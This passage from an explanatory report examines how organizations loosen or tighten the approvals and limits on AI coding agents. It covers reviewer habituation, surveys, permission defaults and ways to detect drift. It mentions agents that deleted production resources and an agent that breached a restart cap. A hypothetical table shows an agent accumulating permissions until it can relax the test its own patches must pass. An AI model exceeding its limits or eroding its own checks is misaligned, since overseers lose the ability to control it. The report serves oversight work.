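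However, a time horizon is a poor guide to which approvals to remove. It describes tasks that the model fails half the time, and it doesn't distinguish a harmless failure from a deleted database. The gains are uneven too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that real work inside AI companies is quite different from the benchmarks. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as what OpenAI finds in its own work and 41 times as long as what Google finds. Naam is criticizing the extrapolations more than METR's measurements. Better models therefore justify more freedom mainly where software can check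 the result, which it can do for restarting a server but not for deciding that nobody needs an old column of customer data.

Better models don't seem to explain all of the change either. The longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, growing steadily instead of jumping with each new model. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so the change was in rare, ambitious uses. The longest turns shortened somewhat from mid-January, as people returned from holiday to different work and the number of users doubled by mid-February.

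Anthropic infers from this evidence that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which would mean people are loosening limits too slowly. But the inference relies on success rates and time horizons, and neither measures how often an agent does serious harm. A company could agree with Anthropic about long coding tasks and still be right to keep all its approval requirements for its live database.

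The work has changed too. Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Expert users also triggered about 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novices. An influx of experts or longer tasks would therefore raise average autonomy even if no one loosened any limits. The sample contained about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, which is too few to show whether individuals changed their behavior.

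The growth in operating work matters even for users who never change their settings. A rule that lets an agent run any Python script is fairly harmless while the agent fixes bugs on a laptop, but it allows much riskier actions once the agent starts deploying code.

### Complacency

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed the same 400 GitHub reviewers over seven months of 2025. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. Inline comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 0.79 in the last.

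Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, with reviewers inspecting less after they had approved many sound changes. They argue that reviewers whose trust was rising only to match the evidence would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. A general rise in leniency doesn't explain the pattern, because approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months. The agents' changes weren't getting smaller either.

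That argument is weaker than it sounds, because attentive reviewers would also comment less if the agents' code improved. All the agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They found that reviewers' experience mattered more than the passage of time, but the two are hard to separate because they increase together for any one reviewer. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog.

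The study is solid evidence that individuals approve more as they gain experience, but only suggestive evidence that they approve too much. An audit of permissions would miss this change, because a team's rule that a person must approve every merge can stay in place while that person reads less and less of each one.

Writing rules in advance may be another cause of complacency. Yan's experiment also included a group who set their own standing rules before the assistant started work. When the assistant later asked them about an action that went beyond their request, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% among people who had to decide on every action individually. The analysis was exploratory, but the gap remained after Yan balanced the mix of actions across the groups. Perhaps people who have written rules feel that they have already dealt with the risk. If engineers behave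 the same way, a register like the shop's could make them less careful about the few requests that still reach them.

Developers give both good and bad reasons for relaxing their oversight of agents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 32% said they watch an agent less closely after it has worked reliably several times, which could be sensible, depending on the number of successes. One interviewee described abandoning review because a delivery was due in three hours, which has nothing to do with the agent's record but would look the same in a log of approvals.

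Salerno and colleagues therefore warn toolmakers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. The warning applies to tools that learn how much freedom to take. In *Hedwig*, Shukla (2026) surveyed 21 engineers and found that the oversight they wanted changed across tasks and over time. Shukla also built a coding agent that adjusts its autonomy based on engineers' edits, approvals and rejections. Such a tool could avoid many pointless prompts, but it might also learn to stop asking because a tired engineer approved everything.

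### Whether organizations have loosened

PYMNTS Intelligence's *Agentic AI Breaks Out of the Sandbox* (2026) reports that 98.3% of chief product officers at US companies with revenues of at least $1 billion refused to give agents meaningful autonomy in August 2025. By November, that share had fallen to 63.3%.

Of the 60 people in the November survey, 38 refused. Even with so few respondents, a fall of that size is very unlikely to be chance. But it is hard to know what changed, because PYMNTS Intelligence describes the other 22 as open to "some level of autonomous access" in one place and as willing to give agents access to directories in another. Access to directories doesn't imply much autonomy, since an agent may be able to open every folder but have to ask before each change.

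The two surveys also covered different mixes of companies. November's published percentages are consistent with a sample of 13 technology firms, 31 goods producers and 16 services firms. In August, 4.3% of services firms reported using agents, which is possible only if at least 23 such firms responded. The different mix can't explain a fall of 35 points, but it means the surveys didn't track a fixed group of companies.

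In November, 22 of the 60 companies were willing to grant agents autonomy, but only 14 were piloting or using them. At least eight companies had therefore become willing without any track record from their own agents. They may have learned from other companies' experience, but their trust didn't accumulate through their own use. Since then, there has also been some movement toward keeping limits. In VentureBeat's surveys, the share of agent-deploying organizations that expected to keep human review doubled between July and August 2026.

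#### Microsoft's defaults

Microsoft's statements about its repair agent do not clearly show that limits have loosened, because they concern different settings. *Expanding the Public Preview of the Azure SRE Agent* (Jain, October 2025) promised that by default the agent "never executes write actions on Azure resources without explicit human approval." Microsoft's 2026 documentation lists autonomous as the default mode for incident response plans.

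| Setting | October 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A new agent's access | Least privilege | Read-only, apart from alerts and monitoring settings |
| Default for the agent as a whole | Approval for every write action | Approval for write actions on Azure infrastructure |
| Default for an incident response plan | None announced | Autonomous |
| Full automation, if the customer chooses it | Available | Available |

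A customer who changes nothing gets much the same outcome in both years, since a new agent still has to ask for write access. Customers could already choose full automation in 2025, and Microsoft offered the same range of choices when it released the product to everyone in March 2026.

Under the 2026 defaults, however, granting write access is enough to let a response plan make repairs without approval. Microsoft has therefore made it easier to loosen limits, at least for response plans, but the defaults don't show that its customers now let agents do more.

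### Calibrated trust and drift

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on how people rely on machines, treats trust as well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much misuse it, and people who trust it too little leave useful automation switched off. On this view, trust should rise when an agent improves, so more autonomy isn't a warning sign in itself.

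Lee and See add that trust should be specific. Someone with well-calibrated trust distinguishes between a machine's functions and notices when conditions change. Forty successful restarts, for example, should increase trust in the agent's restarts and nothing else. The broad rules in Claude Code's settings files are not nearly this specific. Permission to run any Python script covers whatever the script does, so it can't reflect what the agent has shown it can do well.

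The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different process, the normalization of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Hot gas had damaged seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before the Challenger disaster of January 1986. The design didn't allow for such damage, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to accept it. They weren't knowingly reckless, but they judged each decision against the previous ones, so their standard shifted over time.

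The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's final launch. By the calculation the shop used for its rollbacks, 24 clean trials can't rule out a failure rate as high as 11.7%. Challenger also launched in colder weather than any earlier flight, so the record didn't cover those conditions.

Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* discusses an essay in which Johann Rehberger applies the concept of normalized deviance to AI. An organization that ignores a safety rule and gets away with it starts to treat the lapse as normal, which works until a lapse causes a failure. The danger is greatest when failures are rare, because nearly every shortcut turns out fine.

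How an organization responds to a harmless breach of a limit shows whether it is calibrating its trust or drifting. Suppose the shop's agent restarts a server five times in an hour, although its limit is three, and no orders are lost. A shop with calibrated trust finds out why the limit failed and why the server needed five restarts, while a drifting shop raises the limit to five.

#### How small extensions add up

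Barnes and colleagues argue that an agent's authority can grow through steps that each look justified. An agent allowed to write patches might later get permission to edit the pipeline's workflow, and then its deployment thresholds. Together these steps can move control over releases from people to agents without anyone having decided to move it. Barnes and colleagues raise this as an open question and document no case of it.

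The mechanism is plausible because each step can depend on a check that a later step removes. At the shop it might go like this:

| Month | The agent may now | Why it seems safe | Remaining check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write patches for the delivery fee | A colleague reviews every patch | The colleague |
| 4 | Merge small patches without a colleague | A bad patch will fail its canary | The canary |
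| 7 | Rerun a failed canary | Most failures come from an unreliable outside service | The 1% threshold |
| 10 | Move the threshold between 1% and 2% | People approved every earlier request to do so | None that the agent can't influence |

The manager who approves the last change lets the agent relax a test by one percentage point. Combined with its earlier permissions, this means the agent can now write a patch, merge it, retry it and relax the test the patch has to pass. A manager who reviews each new permission alone would miss this, so whoever approves one should look at everything the agent can already do and ask which check the new permission relies on.

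### Limits that became tighter

Organizations sometimes add limits instead of loosening them. After agents deleted production resources, Amazon required a second person's approval for production access, and Railway added a delay before permanent deletion. The AI companies paused some of their own training in 2026 to tighten controls.

Anthropic's auto mode also tightens some limits while it removes human approvals. It suspends permission rules broad enough to let an agent run arbitrary code, such as one allowing any Python script, until the user switches to another mode. It is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were drifting toward switching off permission checks entirely. Auto mode tightens limits for engineers who had already done so. Since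 mid-May, its automated reviewer has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions.

These examples may make companies look more careful than they are. A company has good reason to announce that it tightened a limit after a public failure, but not that an engineer wrote a broader rule. Companies also tend to tighten limits only against the failure that just happened. Railway's delay, for example, applies to deleting a volume but not to wiping one.

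Bad news also affects people differently. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious. Another worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests.

### Deletions, access and other firm limits

Developers' limits on dangerous actions seem firmer than their attention to routine ones. In the same survey, 56% said they would never grant an agent root access, which is full control of a computer, and 62% would never let it see sensitive data. Another 23% would never let it delete files, and 69% were less willing to allow deletion than other actions. Because the survey was conducted only once, it shows that firm limits can coexist with growing carelessness about routine requests, but not whether those limits have held over time.

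People's settings may also permit actions they say they would never allow. A developer can refuse every request to delete a file and still have a rule that lets any Python script run, including one that deletes files. If the laptop also holds a token for the production database, a rule written to avoid a few prompts can let the agent decide whether to change production data, one of the company's most consequential decisions.

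Companies have most clearly loosened limits on merging low-risk code changes. There is much less evidence that they have loosened limits on the most consequential decisions, such as deletions and access grants, than that people grant agents more autonomy overall. Nobody seems to have published a record of one company's rules for deletions or access grants over several years.

### How an organization could notice loosening

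The shop could detect most loosening from records it already has, if it counts routine and consequential operations separately. Suppose its agent takes 10,000 actions a month, including 50 deletions in staging that people must approve. If the agent began running all 50 without approval, the overall share of unapproved actions would rise by only half a percentage point.

Barnes and colleagues suggest measuring how often people override an agent. Overrides fall when the agent improves, but also when people stop checking its work. Planting errors for engineers to catch can help show which has happened. If overrides fall and engineers still catch as many planted errors as before, the agent has probably improved. If they catch fewer, they are paying less attention, though the agent may also have improved.

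Yu and colleagues propose flagging long runs of consecutive approvals for a second look, rotating reviewers, and showing each reviewer their own approval rate alongside later defects. How long a run must be to look suspicious depends on how many proposals are bad. If 3% are bad, a perfect reviewer has a 30% chance of approving any given 40 in a row, so a run of 40 is weak evidence of careless reviewing. For 100 in a row, the chance is about 5%.

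Other signs are in the settings and in the register.

| Sign | Where to look | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People add permission rules but never remove any | Monthly copies of agents' settings files | New tools need new rules |
| Rules become broader, from one command to a whole interpreter | The same copies | The agent runs in a sandbox with no credentials |
| Temporary exceptions outlast their end date | The register's expiry field, compared with live settings | Someone renewed the exception and forgot to record it |
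| Approvals take less time than reading the proposal would | Timestamps on requests and responses | The engineer had already seen the evidence elsewhere |
| Someone raises a limit soon after the agent breaches it | The history of changes to thresholds and caps | The old limit was wrong |
| An agent's account gains rights that no entry in the register requires | A list of the credentials the agent can reach | A new task needs them, and the register is out of date |

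Each of these has an innocent explanation, so someone at the shop other than the engineer whose approvals are in question should investigate. The head of engineering could compare the current settings with those of a year earlier, since a month's changes will usually look too small to matter. Any setting that has been loosened without a signed entry in the register should require approval again until its owner justifies the change.
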